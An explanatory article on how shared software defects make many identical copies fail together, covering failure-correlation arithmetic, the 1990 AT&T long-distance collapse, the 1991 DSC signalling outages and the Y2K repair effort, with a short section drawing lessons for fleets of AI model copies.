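# Simultaneous failures of identical software as precedents for AI fleets

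## How one defect can fail many copies at once

A common-cause failure is the failure of several machines at about the same time for a single reason, such as a flood or a power cut. Shared software can also cause one. When many machines run the same program, they all have the same defects, and a single event can bring them all down within seconds or hours. Telephone exchanges, office computers, cloud services and driverless cars have all failed this way since 1990. Here, a fleet means all the running copies of one piece of software or one AI model, whatever machines they run on.

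### Copying software copies its faults

Physical parts mostly fail by wearing out. The bearings in a thousand identical pumps wear at different rates, depending on load, heat, dirt and luck, so they fail on different days and a repair crew can deal with them one at a time. Designers of older nuclear protection systems similarly assumed that any common failure of analogue equipment would come from slow processes such as corrosion, according to *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency report on instrumentation and control (I&C) in nuclear plants.

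Software does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call it "pure design" because every software failure results from a design fault, and every design fault from a human mistake. Copying a program reproduces the mistake exactly. The IAEA points out that identical software modules can be expected to respond identically to the same inputs. This includes wrong responses. A shared defect is a fault present in every copy because the copies are identical.

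Shared defects undermine the usual remedy for unreliable parts, which is to carry a spare. Suppose two units each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If they run the same software on the same input, the chance is still one in a thousand, because whatever stops the main unit also stops the spare. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, the computers that track a rocket's position and orientation, with identical hardware and software. During the launch in 1996, a number grew too large for the space the program allotted to it, and the active unit shut down. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, so the rocket had no working unit and was lost.

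### Defects and triggers

Testers would find a shared defect before release if it caused trouble all the time, so the dangerous ones do nothing for months or years. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" until some input activates it. According to the paper, most faults left in large programs are activated only by a complicated combination of internal state and outside requests, which rarely occurs and can be very hard to reproduce. Such a fault is a latent defect, and its trigger is the event that makes it cause a failure.

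A common-cause failure requires the same fault in several components and an event that activates it in all of them concurrently. The IAEA considers failures concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair or recovery. Two servers that crash an hour apart have therefore failed concurrently if the repair takes a day, but not if it takes five minutes.

Latent faults and common triggers call for different defences. Nobody can prove a sizeable program free of faults, but an operator has some control over what reaches all the copies at once. The IAEA report gives equal weight to avoiding common triggers and avoiding latent faults. Among other measures, it suggests a rule against modifying parameters in several redundant channels at the same time. Software companies apply much the same idea when they release a change to a small part of a fleet first.

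Triggers come in four kinds:

- A pushed change: a vendor or operator sends an update or a new setting to every copy, as happened before the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.
- A clock: every copy reaches the same date, counter value or leap second at the same moment.
- A failed neighbour: one copy fails, and the messages or load it passes on make others fail, as in the AT&T telephone collapse of 1990.
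- A local event: something goes wrong at one copy only, such as the bad sensor readings that activated MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Pushed changes, clocks and failed neighbours make copies fail together. Local events, as a rule, do not.

Pushed changes regularly cause problems. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported a run of problems in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. They also give a reason to expect more. AI tools are uncovering vulnerabilities, and companies are rushing to patch them before attackers can exploit them, but hurried patches can cause glitches of their own. An update can introduce a new defect instead of triggering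 an old one, in which case the defect and its trigger reach the fleet together.

A date or clock change can trigger the same defect in many copies of a program, even if the machines running them have never communicated. If the program mishandles 29 February or the switch to daylight saving time, both examples from the IAEA, every copy that reaches that date will mishandle it.

A cascade is a failure that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of component A is an external fault for component B, which relies on A. The IAEA report describes how this can happen among redundant processors. One fails and does not send data that the others need at the start of their next cycle, so they fail too. Load can also spread failures. Some defects show only when load passes a certain level, and a copy that drops out may leave its share of the work to neighbours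 that were already close to that level.

When the trigger is local, the copies fail one by one, even though they all share the defect. Investigators may mistake the first few failures for unrelated accidents. The boundary between a local trigger and a common one, which reaches all copies at about the same time, is not perfectly sharp. An earthquake, for example, can disturb equipment throughout a plant within a few seconds. Each copy then receives a local disturbance, but the earthquake is a common trigger.

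### The arithmetic of independent and shared failure

If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, the average number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 a month. That average is the same whatever causes the failures, but the spread around it depends on whether the copies fail independently.

Suppose first that the copies fail independently. If each of N copies has a probability p of failing in a given month, the standard deviation of the number of failures, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(Np(1 − p)). For a million copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the average is 1,000 failures a month and the standard deviation is √999, or about 32. About 95 months in 100 will have between roughly 940 and 1,060 failures, so a manager can predict how many repair staff to hire.

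Now suppose that all copies share one trigger, which has a 0.001 probability of occurring in any month. If it occurs, every copy fails; otherwise none does. The average is still 1,000 failures a month, but no month can have exactly 1,000. The standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), about 31,600, which is a thousand times larger than if the copies failed independently.

| | Independent failures | One common trigger |
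|---|---|---|
| Average failures per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 32 | about 31,600 |
| Chance of a month with no failures | less than 1 in 10^434 | 99.9% |
| Chance that the whole fleet fails in a month | 1 in 10^3,000,000 | 0.1% |

Real fleets lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, with 0 for independence and 1 for always failing together. The standard deviation is then √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). A correlation of only 0.001, which nobody would notice by comparing two machines, raises it from 32 to about 1,000, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 3,200. The increase is so large because ρ is multiplied by N − 1. As copies are added, the variation from independent failures shrinks relative to the size of the fleet, but the variation from correlated failures does not.

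The same arithmetic explains why a good record is weak evidence about the worst case. If a million copies fail independently, one month of operation amounts to a million trials, and a hidden weakness soon shows up in the number of failures. But if a common trigger would make every copy fail, the whole fleet's month counts as a single trial. A fleet with a 0.1% monthly risk of total failure has an 89% chance of getting through ten years without one. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the monthly risk is no higher than 0.1%, an observer would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a total failure.

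A record of failure-free operation is a guide to future reliability only if the future resembles the past. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for digital systems it is usually impossible to extrapolate from failure-free operation in one context to acceptable performance in another, even a similar one, because digital behaviour does not change smoothly with its inputs. A bridge that has carried nine tonnes will probably carry eight, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. Past operation also provides no record of how software will handle a date that has not arrived or an update that nobody has written.

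Nuclear safety systems spend most of their time on standby, and some failures freeze their outputs without raising an alarm, so a failure can go unnoticed until a test or an accident calls on the system. Failures on demand are also so rare that the IAEA considers the usual statistical method for hardware, compiling failure data from many installations, not generally useful for this software. It quotes an international standard that suggests one failure in 10,000 demands as the limit on the reliability claimed for a single system, even one with software written to the highest quality criteria.

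### Five measures for comparing failures

Specialists have not settled on a common yardstick for such events. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to measure dependability, though they did define an outage as the period in which a system delivers incorrect service and a restoration as the return to correct service. Five measures, partly built on those definitions, allow a comparison between a telephone network and a fleet of cars:

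- Time from trigger to full reach runs from the triggering event to the point at which the failure has hit as many copies as it ever will.
- Time to find the cause runs from the first failure until engineers have identified the defect.
- Time to repair runs from the first failure until the affected copies work correctly again. It can be shorter than the time to find the cause, because a rollback (a return to the previous version) sometimes restores service before anyone understands what went wrong.
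- Share of the fleet hit is the number of copies that failed, divided by the number running.
- Cost counts money or lives, including the losses of people who merely depended on the failed machines.

How long a failure takes to reach the whole fleet, compared with how long engineers take to stop it, matters more than either time alone. If the failure needs days and engineers can stop it in an hour, most copies escape. If it needs only minutes, people can only clean up afterwards. A failure that affects a small fraction of a large fleet can still do serious harm, because that fraction may include the computers of hospitals and airlines. When the trigger is local, there is no clear point at which the failure has reached the whole fleet, so the number of copies that fail before somebody withdraws the rest is a more useful measure.

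### Why AI models invite the comparison

A company that deploys an AI model runs many copies of it. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single company could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", but stressed that AI systems could not yet do everything human workers do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that a few similar models are likely to power many agents, because only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced models. (An AI agent is a model that takes a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

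Like a computer and its identical spare, AI agents that use the same underlying model can fail together, but their failure is less visible. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when such agents check one another's work, one unusual input can mislead them all. Their agreement then looks like confirmation. A computer crash shows that something is wrong, but an agent that has misjudged its task may keep working, and so may all its copies.

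Some experimental evidence suggests that language-model agents fail together, and that using models from different companies protects against this less than one might expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. If this holds outside the simulation, a shared defect could extend beyond the copies of one model. The experiments do not show how the effect grows with the number of agents, which matters most for fleets of millions.

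## The AT&T long-distance collapse of 1990

On the afternoon of Monday 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network stopped going through, and service took nine hours to return to normal. AT&T carried around 70% of long-distance traffic in the United States. Its earlier failures had been local or regional, but this one affected the whole country. A software update that AT&T had installed a month earlier caused the failure.

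### The network and its safeguards

A telephone switch connects incoming lines to outgoing ones. AT&T's 4ESS (No. 4 Electronic Switching System) was a large computer-controlled switch for long-distance calls. *No. 4 ESS* (Spencer, 1977) called it the largest single development project of the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. The first one went into service in Chicago in January 1976. By 1990 AT&T had 114, each able to handle up to 700,000 calls an hour, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper on the collapse.

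The 4ESS switches carried the callers' voices, while a separate signalling network carried the short data messages that set up each call. Before a switch committed a line, it used this network to check that the switch at the far end could take the call. Switches also used signalling messages to track which of the others were working. A switch that lost contact with the signalling network could not set up calls, even if all its voice lines were intact.

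Engineers had good reasons to trust the system. A switch could send a call along any of 14 routes, so the network could work around the loss of any one switch. The switches constantly checked themselves and one another for faults, an arrangement Burke calls "paranoid democracy". A switch that detected a problem stopped accepting calls, restarted its software and resumed service four to six seconds later. AT&T expected each switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years.

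### From one reset to a national failure

In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new code into the processors that connected its switches to the signalling network. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the change in an interview with the trade magazine *Telephony*, reposted in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). Under the old code, a switch that had reset itself sent out a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. The new code saved time by having the switch resume sending calls without this message, and its neighbours took the first call message as the sign that it was back.

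The new code caused no major trouble for a month. Then, at about 2:25 p.m. Eastern time on 15 January, the following happened:

1. A piece of equipment that connected lines to a switch in New York developed a fault. The switch told its neighbours to stop sending calls and reset itself, which took four to six seconds.
2. New York went back into service and sent out call messages. A neighbouring switch received the first one and began updating its record of which switches were working.
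3. A second call message from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second after the first, before the neighbour had finished. Because of a defect in the new code, the neighbour's signalling processor overwrote data that it needed.
4. The processor detected the damage and shut itself down to reset. A duplicate processor took over, but it ran the same code, and another closely spaced pair of messages stopped it too.
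5. The neighbour, now cut off from the signalling network, told other switches that it was out of service. When it recovered, it sent out call messages of its own, which put its neighbours in the position described in step 2.

Accounts of the original fault in New York differ. Seese blamed the line equipment, as did AT&T in a technical statement summarised by the news site BTW Media. Burke writes that a routine self-test showed the switch was near its load limit. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that the failure could have started at any switch, so the difference matters little for the cascade.

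In *Crashing The System*, part of a history of computer crime, Sterling writes that the next switches to fail were in Atlanta, St Louis and Detroit, and that the network was crippled about ten minutes after the first reset.

The number of switches that reset is less clear. Seese said that all 114 had the new code, and AT&T told its staff that the failure had affected every switch, in answers posted in the same online digest as Tamkin (1990). Sterling writes that only 80 switches used the new signalling system and that the 34 still on an older one were unaffected. Sims (1990), in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, also reported that the older system was still handling most calls. Both accounts could be true if all 114 switches lost traffic but only those on the new system kept resetting.

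### The misplaced "break"

The defect was apparently one misplaced instruction in a program written in the C language. C has a statement called `switch`, unrelated to telephone switches, which selects a block of code to run according to, for example, the type of message received. The instruction `break` leaves the nearest enclosing `switch` or loop. It does not leave an `if`, but the programmer seems to have expected it to. The fragment below simplifies Burke's reconstruction:

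```c
switch (message_type) {
case CALL_MESSAGE:
    if (sender_marked_out_of_service) {
        if (write_buffer_empty)
            mark_sender_in_service();  /* first message: sender is back */
        else
            break;                     /* second message: meant to leave

the if, but leaves the switch */
    }
    set_up_pointers();                 /* the break skips this line */
    break;
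}
process_optional_data();               /* runs anyway, overwrites data */
```

When the first message arrives, the buffer (a temporary store) is empty. The program marks the sender as working, sets up the pointers that show where the message's data belong in memory, and continues normally. If a second message arrives while the buffer is still in use, the program reaches the first `break` and skips the line that sets up the pointers. It then processes the optional data without them and overwrites other data in memory. Deleting the `else` and its `break` would have given the intended result.

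*TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an application note for a software-testing tool, gives a slightly different code fragment, with the faulty `break` in the other branch of the `if`, but the mistake is the same. BTW Media cautions that accounts of the `break` are secondary and that the original code is not public. AT&T confirmed the timing condition and the damaged data in a statement, and these are enough to explain the cascade.

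### Why resets spread the failure

A reset clears temporary errors but restarts the same program, so every switch came back with the defect intact and a backlog of calls to send. The procedure meant to isolate a faulty switch therefore ended each time with a burst of the messages that could bring down its neighbours.

The failure could spread even if a recovering switch had only a small chance of bringing down any particular neighbour. Suppose that the switch sends calls to 113 others, and that each has a probability q of receiving two messages too close together and resetting. One reset then causes 113q further resets on average. If q is below 1 in 113, or about 0.9%, each round of resets tends to be smaller than the last until the resets stop, but if q is higher, the rounds tend to grow. In Sterling's account, New York's reset brought down three switches, well above the average of one needed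 to keep the failure going.

As the failure spread, q rose because the switches still working received the traffic that others had refused, so messages reached them closer together. Callers who could not get through also dialled again, which added to the load.

AT&T's engineers first tried their standard remedies, which failed. By late afternoon they had traced the trouble to the new software. They eventually stopped the cascade by suspending traffic on the backup signalling links, which by Sterling's estimate cut the harmful messages by about half. Fewer messages then arrived close together, so switches could finish updating their records without interruption. AT&T said the override took place at about 10 p.m. and full service returned at 11:30 p.m. Burke attributes the recovery to lower network loads by that hour. The usual late-evening fall in calls would have helped in the same way as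 the override.

The defect was still in the switches when service returned. On Tuesday AT&T began rolling back the software. It then reproduced the failure in a laboratory, corrected the code, tested it and restored the backup links. The laboratory result was good evidence against a popular theory that hackers had crashed the network. According to Sterling, finding the exact fault by going through the software line by line took a couple of weeks, far longer than restoring service.

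### Calls and money lost

Estimates of blocked calls range from 50 million to 70 million. Burke gives "over 50 million", and Sterling gives about 70 million. According to BTW Media, the news agency UPI reported 50 million at the time. AT&T counted 148 million attempted calls that day, of which 83 million went through, leaving 65 million that did not.

AT&T's figure covers the whole day and includes calls that would have failed anyway. The company said it handled 110 million calls on a normal business day and completed 80 to 85 million, so 25 to 30 million failed for reasons such as a busy line. Subtracting those leaves 35 to 40 million extra failures, many of which must have been repeated attempts by the same callers. About 35 million calls got through during the outage.

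In the best-known estimate of the financial loss, Burke says unconnected calls cost AT&T alone more than $60 million. BTW Media found no confirmed dollar figure. Burke's figure equals about $1.20 for each of 50 million blocked calls, as if nobody had called back later. AT&T completed about as many calls that day as on a normal business day, so it probably lost less revenue than that.

The losses of AT&T's customers are even harder to add up. Sims reported that businesses put their missed sales at tens of millions of dollars. One telemarketing company in Omaha sent about 800 staff home early and estimated its own loss at $65,000 to $75,000. The damage would have been worse on an ordinary Monday, but 15 January was a public holiday and many offices were closed. AT&T operators added to the damage by refusing at first to give callers the dialling codes for rival networks.

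### The local outages of 1991

Eighteen months later, local telephone networks failed in several American cities within a week. The failures all involved signal transfer points, computers that relay messages in a signalling network. The ones that failed were made by DSC Communications of Plano, Texas.

| Date in 1991 | Area | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, D.C., Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
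| 26 June | Los Angeles area | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Pittsburgh again | 1 million | 3 hours |

These figures come from a report by DSC and Bell Communications Research, described in Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991). The 12 million in the headline includes the Pittsburgh customers twice. Counting them once gives 11.4 million.

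DSC first explained the failures to a congressional subcommittee in July. Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software* reprints part of a *Washington Post* report on the hearing. Between December 1990 and April 1991, DSC had distributed a small software change to five of the seven regional telephone companies. New software normally went through four months of testing, but DSC judged this change too small to need it. Three binary digits in the change were wrong. When a minor fault occurred, the computers produced floods of erroneous messages instead of routing calls around the fault as they were supposed to, and these crowded out the messages that set up calls.

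By November the explanation had changed somewhat. Deseret News reported that DSC had found a deficiency while field-testing a major update in June, and that an employee had typed a 6 instead of a D in the 23-character patch meant to correct it. The two accounts disagree about the origin and date of the change, but they may describe the same error. In hexadecimal, a notation programmers use for binary data, D stands for 1101 and 6 for 0110, which differ in three of their four digits.

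The search for the cause took longer than any of the outages. DSC sent about six engineers to each affected area while 200 others searched at headquarters. On 4 July they narrowed the problem to 200 lines of code, which they had to read by eye. They found the error the next day, nine days after the first failure. Even with the shared defect known, the trigger was still unknown, and telephone executives could not say why networks on opposite coasts had failed so close together.

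### Mandatory outage reports

In 1991 nobody could say whether such failures were becoming more common, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, had little information about outages. After the DSC failures, the FCC decided to require formal reports. Its *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules* (1991) proposed a reporting rule in September, shortly after a power failure at AT&T switches in New York disrupted three airports.

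The FCC adopted the rule on 13 February 1992. According to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of the start of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. A full written report was due within 30 days. According to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), reporting began on 6 April 1992, and the FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. Final reports also had to analyze the root cause. An industry committee circulated the reports so that companies could avoid repeating each other's failures.

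GAO also surveyed the companies about 1990 and 1991, before the rule existed. Software problems caused 198 of the 1,006 outages they reported, but those outages affected 37 million of the 69 million customers affected overall. The average software outage affected about 187,000 customers, compared with 29,000 for hardware. One software outage in 1990 affected 21.7 million customers. GAO does not name it, though the AT&T collapse is the obvious candidate. Without it, the software average is still about 78,000 customers per outage.

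### The limits of testing and duplicate equipment

AT&T said that it had tested the December update rigorously but had not predicted this combination of events. The TCAT application note argues that the tests cannot have run the branch containing the faulty `break`, because testers would have noticed the result. It recommends tests that run every branch at least once. Such tests would probably have exposed the defect if somebody had checked the output, but the testers would have had to think of sending a second message while the processor was still handling the first.

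The defect also went unnoticed during a month of live service that included the busy Christmas season. Heavy traffic alone could not trigger it. A switch had to reset first, and resets were rare. DSC said in July 1991 that its own faulty change had been in use for two to six months before the first outage.

AT&T had plenty of spare equipment, but the spares shared the defect. Each signalling processor had a duplicate that failed in the same way. *Time* magazine's *Ghost in The Machine* (1990) reports that dozens of backup computers across the country took over New York's work and showed the same symptoms. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* that the faulty code was part of an attempt to add redundancy.

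Equipment that ran different software kept working. In Sterling's account, the 34 switches on the older signalling system saved AT&T from complete collapse and helped engineers see that the new system was at fault. AT&T's rivals MCI and US Sprint used the same new signalling technology but reported no failures. The Pacific Stock Exchange, whose trading network could switch to another carrier, had minimal interruption.

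## Y2K: repairing a flaw whose date was known

AT&T's testers missed their defect because they did not know what would trigger it. With the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, people knew in advance that many programs would mishandle dates from 1 January 2000 onwards. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before that date. Computers failed in many countries anyway, but few of the failures did serious harm. People still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or whether none was coming.

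### Two digits for a year

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers saved space by leaving out the first two digits of the year, so 1998 became 98. They expected owners to replace the programs before this mattered, according to the first report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Neumann (2020) recalls in *Y2K Redux* that the team behind Multics, an early operating system, already realised in 1965 that the business language COBOL had a Y2K problem.

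A program that stores years as two digits cannot tell 2000 from 1900. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for US federal agencies, warned of errors wherever programs used dates to calculate, compare or sort. The table gives an example of each.

| Task | Result in 1999 | Result in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the age of a woman born in 1934 | 99 − 34 = 65 (right) | 00 − 34 = −34 (wrong) |
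| Check whether a card valid until the end of 2001 has expired | 01 is less than 99, so yes (wrong) | 01 is not less than 00, so no (right) |
| Sort three years of records, oldest first | 97, 98, 99 (right) | 00, 98, 99 (wrong) |

A program that ignored minus signs would calculate the woman's age as 34 and might stop her pension. The card check fails before 2000 because it looks ahead to the expiry date, and it works again once the current year is also in the 2000s. Some failures therefore happened before midnight on 31 December 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999.

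AT&T's misplaced `break` was the same defect in every switch, so one correction would fix them all. But the two-digit year was a common habit that programmers had written into millions of different programs in different ways, and somebody had to find and correct it in each one. The wrong dates that appeared in January 2000 show this variety. Slot machines in Delaware read the year as 1900, some medical claims carried the year 2099, a weather display for pilots jumped to 2010, and an energy-management computer in a Chicago federal building showed 4 January 1980.

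Widely sold programs were still fleets within this larger problem. A supplier could correct such a program once, but most copies ran on users' own machines, and each user had to install the correction.

### From inventory to contingency plan

Organisations first had to find out what computers they had. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) cites the chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion as saying that no federal agency had a complete inventory before Y2K. The 1997 guide told agencies to record each system's programming language, owner, links to other systems, and whether its source code (the text that programmers write and edit) still existed. If the source code was missing, the agency might have to replace the program.

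Agencies could not repair everything in time, so they ranked their systems by how badly a failure would hurt the agency's work and by when it was likely to happen. The Department of Housing and Urban Development did the same for the links between its systems and those of its partners. It tested the riskiest links with the current date, then with future dates.

Programmers then converted the code, or the owner replaced or retired the system. Data links needed particular care, because a repaired program might receive old-style dates from an unrepaired one. GAO's guide recommended "bridges", small programs that translated between the two formats.

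The guide described a four-stage testing method from IBM: test each module alone, then related modules together, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. The essential Y2K test was to set the clock forward and see what happened. Agencies needed separate machines for this, because a false date on a working system could contaminate real records. The Defense Department reported 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large tests of connected systems. It chose what to include by tracing the path of information through its computers during each main mission.

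Organisations made contingency plans for faults the tests had missed. They prepared to work by hand, put extra staff on duty over the New Year, and decided what to do if a partner sent bad data or none.

The federal government started slowly. In May 1997, 21% of the most important systems at its 24 main departments and agencies were ready for 2000. By the end of August, only half of the 24 had finished assessing their systems. By December 1999, 99.9% of the most important systems were ready.

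### Expansion and windowing

Expansion, the thorough way to convert a program, replaced every two-digit year with four digits. This removed the ambiguity, but it enlarged every file that contained a date and changed the file's layout, so every program that read the file had to be changed too.

Windowing left the data alone. As ESJ's *a/d trends* (1999), a trade magazine column, explained, programmers inserted code at each date that chose the century by means of a "pivot year". With a pivot of 20, the rule is:

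```
if yy < 20:  year = 2000 + yy
else:        year = 1900 + yy
```

With windowing, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. According to *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999), this was quicker than expanding years to four digits, and organisations short of time used it most.

Two digits can still distinguish only 100 years, however. With a pivot of 20, a patient born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015. Programs with different pivots can also read the same date differently when they exchange data. A program with a pivot of 20 reads the year 35 as 1935, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2035. Every fixed window also runs out, so on 1 January 2020 a program with a pivot of 20 reads the year as 1920.

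Officials knew in 1999 that the windows would run out. Some told Dorobek that agencies would replace the windowed systems before then. Don Arnold of the contractor Wang Federal Systems replied that people had said the same about the original two-digit programs. The Agriculture Department set up a database of its windowed systems and when each window ended. Kathleen Adams, a former Social Security systems official, did not expect windowing to be "a big deal".

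Adams was mostly right, though some windows did run out. One large insurer's first bills of 2020 treated the year as 1920, according to the consultancy Aite-Novarica's *Considering the Y2K Problem—Again*. The best-known case, New York's parking meters, is less certain. They stopped taking card payments on 2 January 2020, and the city said the supplier had never changed the payment software's end date of 1 January. Ducklin points out in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* that a hundred-year error should have shown up on New Year's Day. The supplier may have forgotten to extend an ordinary expiry date.

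Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs, had a similar fault. Its program recognised two-digit years only up to 19, so from 1 January 2020 unpatched copies could put the wrong date on incoming data. Splunk was founded in 2003, so this was a new mistake rather than a leftover Y2K repair. The company could automatically update the copies on its own cloud service, but other customers had to patch their own installations.

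Some organisations did even less than windowing and just set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, described most repairs outside the United States as temporary clock rollbacks that would need permanent fixes later.

### Deadlines, audits and legal protection

Software projects usually run late, and managers usually accept the delay, but nobody could postpone 1 January 2000. Congress used the date to put pressure on federal agencies. Its committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K in four years, and one House subcommittee graded each agency on a public report card. The Department of Energy told GAO that the grades got senior managers' attention. From May 1997, agencies also had to send quarterly progress reports to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

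Auditors checked the agencies' claims. The Defense Department's inspector general and the armed services' auditors produced more than 200 reports on Y2K. Emergency funding also helped. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion, which agencies could use for problems they found late.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that the law against misleading investors covered Y2K, and took action against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready. But companies were reluctant to tell one another what they had found, because a firm that said a product was safe might be sued if the product failed, and competitors that worked together risked breaking antitrust law.

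In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith and eased concerns about antitrust law. Large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional meetings on faults, tests and repairs. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged the parties to fix problems before going to court.

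### The bill

Nobody kept a common set of accounts. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code to be checked, repaired and tested. The Senate committee collected these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
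| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Even the American estimates differ by a factor of two. One reason may be that replacing an old computer counted as a Y2K repair even if the owner would have bought a new one a year or two later. The Commerce Department recognised that some of the spending only brought purchases forward. The totals therefore overstate the extra cost of the date problem by an amount that nobody has measured.

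### What failed in 2000

The most serious known military failure began at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, on the evening of 31 December in Washington, when a ground station that processed data from American reconnaissance satellites stopped working. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told CBS News and other reporters that a backup started shortly before midnight Washington time and could process more than half of the incoming data. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the satellites were all but blind for nearly three days. In the Deseret News article *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon denied this and said the backup had reached about 90% of normal capacity by the time the main system was working again on the night of 2 January.

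The Pentagon's own Y2K repair apparently caused this failure. Bacon said experts had tested each part of the patch but never the whole system, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer.

At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, a program called Pathlan failed silently. The hospital used it to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. Pathlan combined a blood test with the mother's weight, the length of the pregnancy and her age, which strongly affects the risk. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* quotes the hospital's acting chief executive as saying that the age variable went wrong. As a result, 154 women were told that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug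 caused error in Down's screening*.

Nobody noticed the error for four months. The hospital trust carried out about 18,000 such tests a year, or 6,000 in four months. Fewer than 3% of the results were therefore wrong in this way, and each looked like a normal result. No other British hospital used Pathlan for this purpose, so the error affected only this trust.

Elsewhere the failures were mostly a nuisance:

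- By mid-February 872 senders had submitted at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Officials traced most of them to health providers that had not upgraded their software.
- A system that warns airports of dangerous changes in wind failed at eight sites for about two hours. GAO noted that this could have affected flights in severe weather.
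- Some shops charged customers' credit cards twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to a payment program called CyberCash.
- Repairs to a billing system in Manatee County, Florida, went wrong, and 20,000 customers received correct utility bills a month late.

These lists are incomplete. Companies and governments had no reason to publicise a fault they had quickly repaired. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported many there. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems. But the committee did not verify each incident on its own list, and some may have had nothing to do with dates.

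### The dispute over the spending

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that most of the work was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and that a few critical systems needed them. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means waiting until something goes wrong and then repairing it, as people do with most software faults.

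Quiggin's main evidence is that Italy, along with small businesses and schools that had made no preparations, came through without serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and several English-speaking governments and organisations had warned their citizens against travel to poorly prepared countries. Quiggin adds that 1999 had already tested many systems, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then, and no critical system reportedly failed.

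He explains the spending by incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if all went well and might be sued if anything broke. Repairing everything avoided that risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the repairs had worked. English-speaking countries, where lawsuits play a larger part in public life than in Italy, spent most eagerly.

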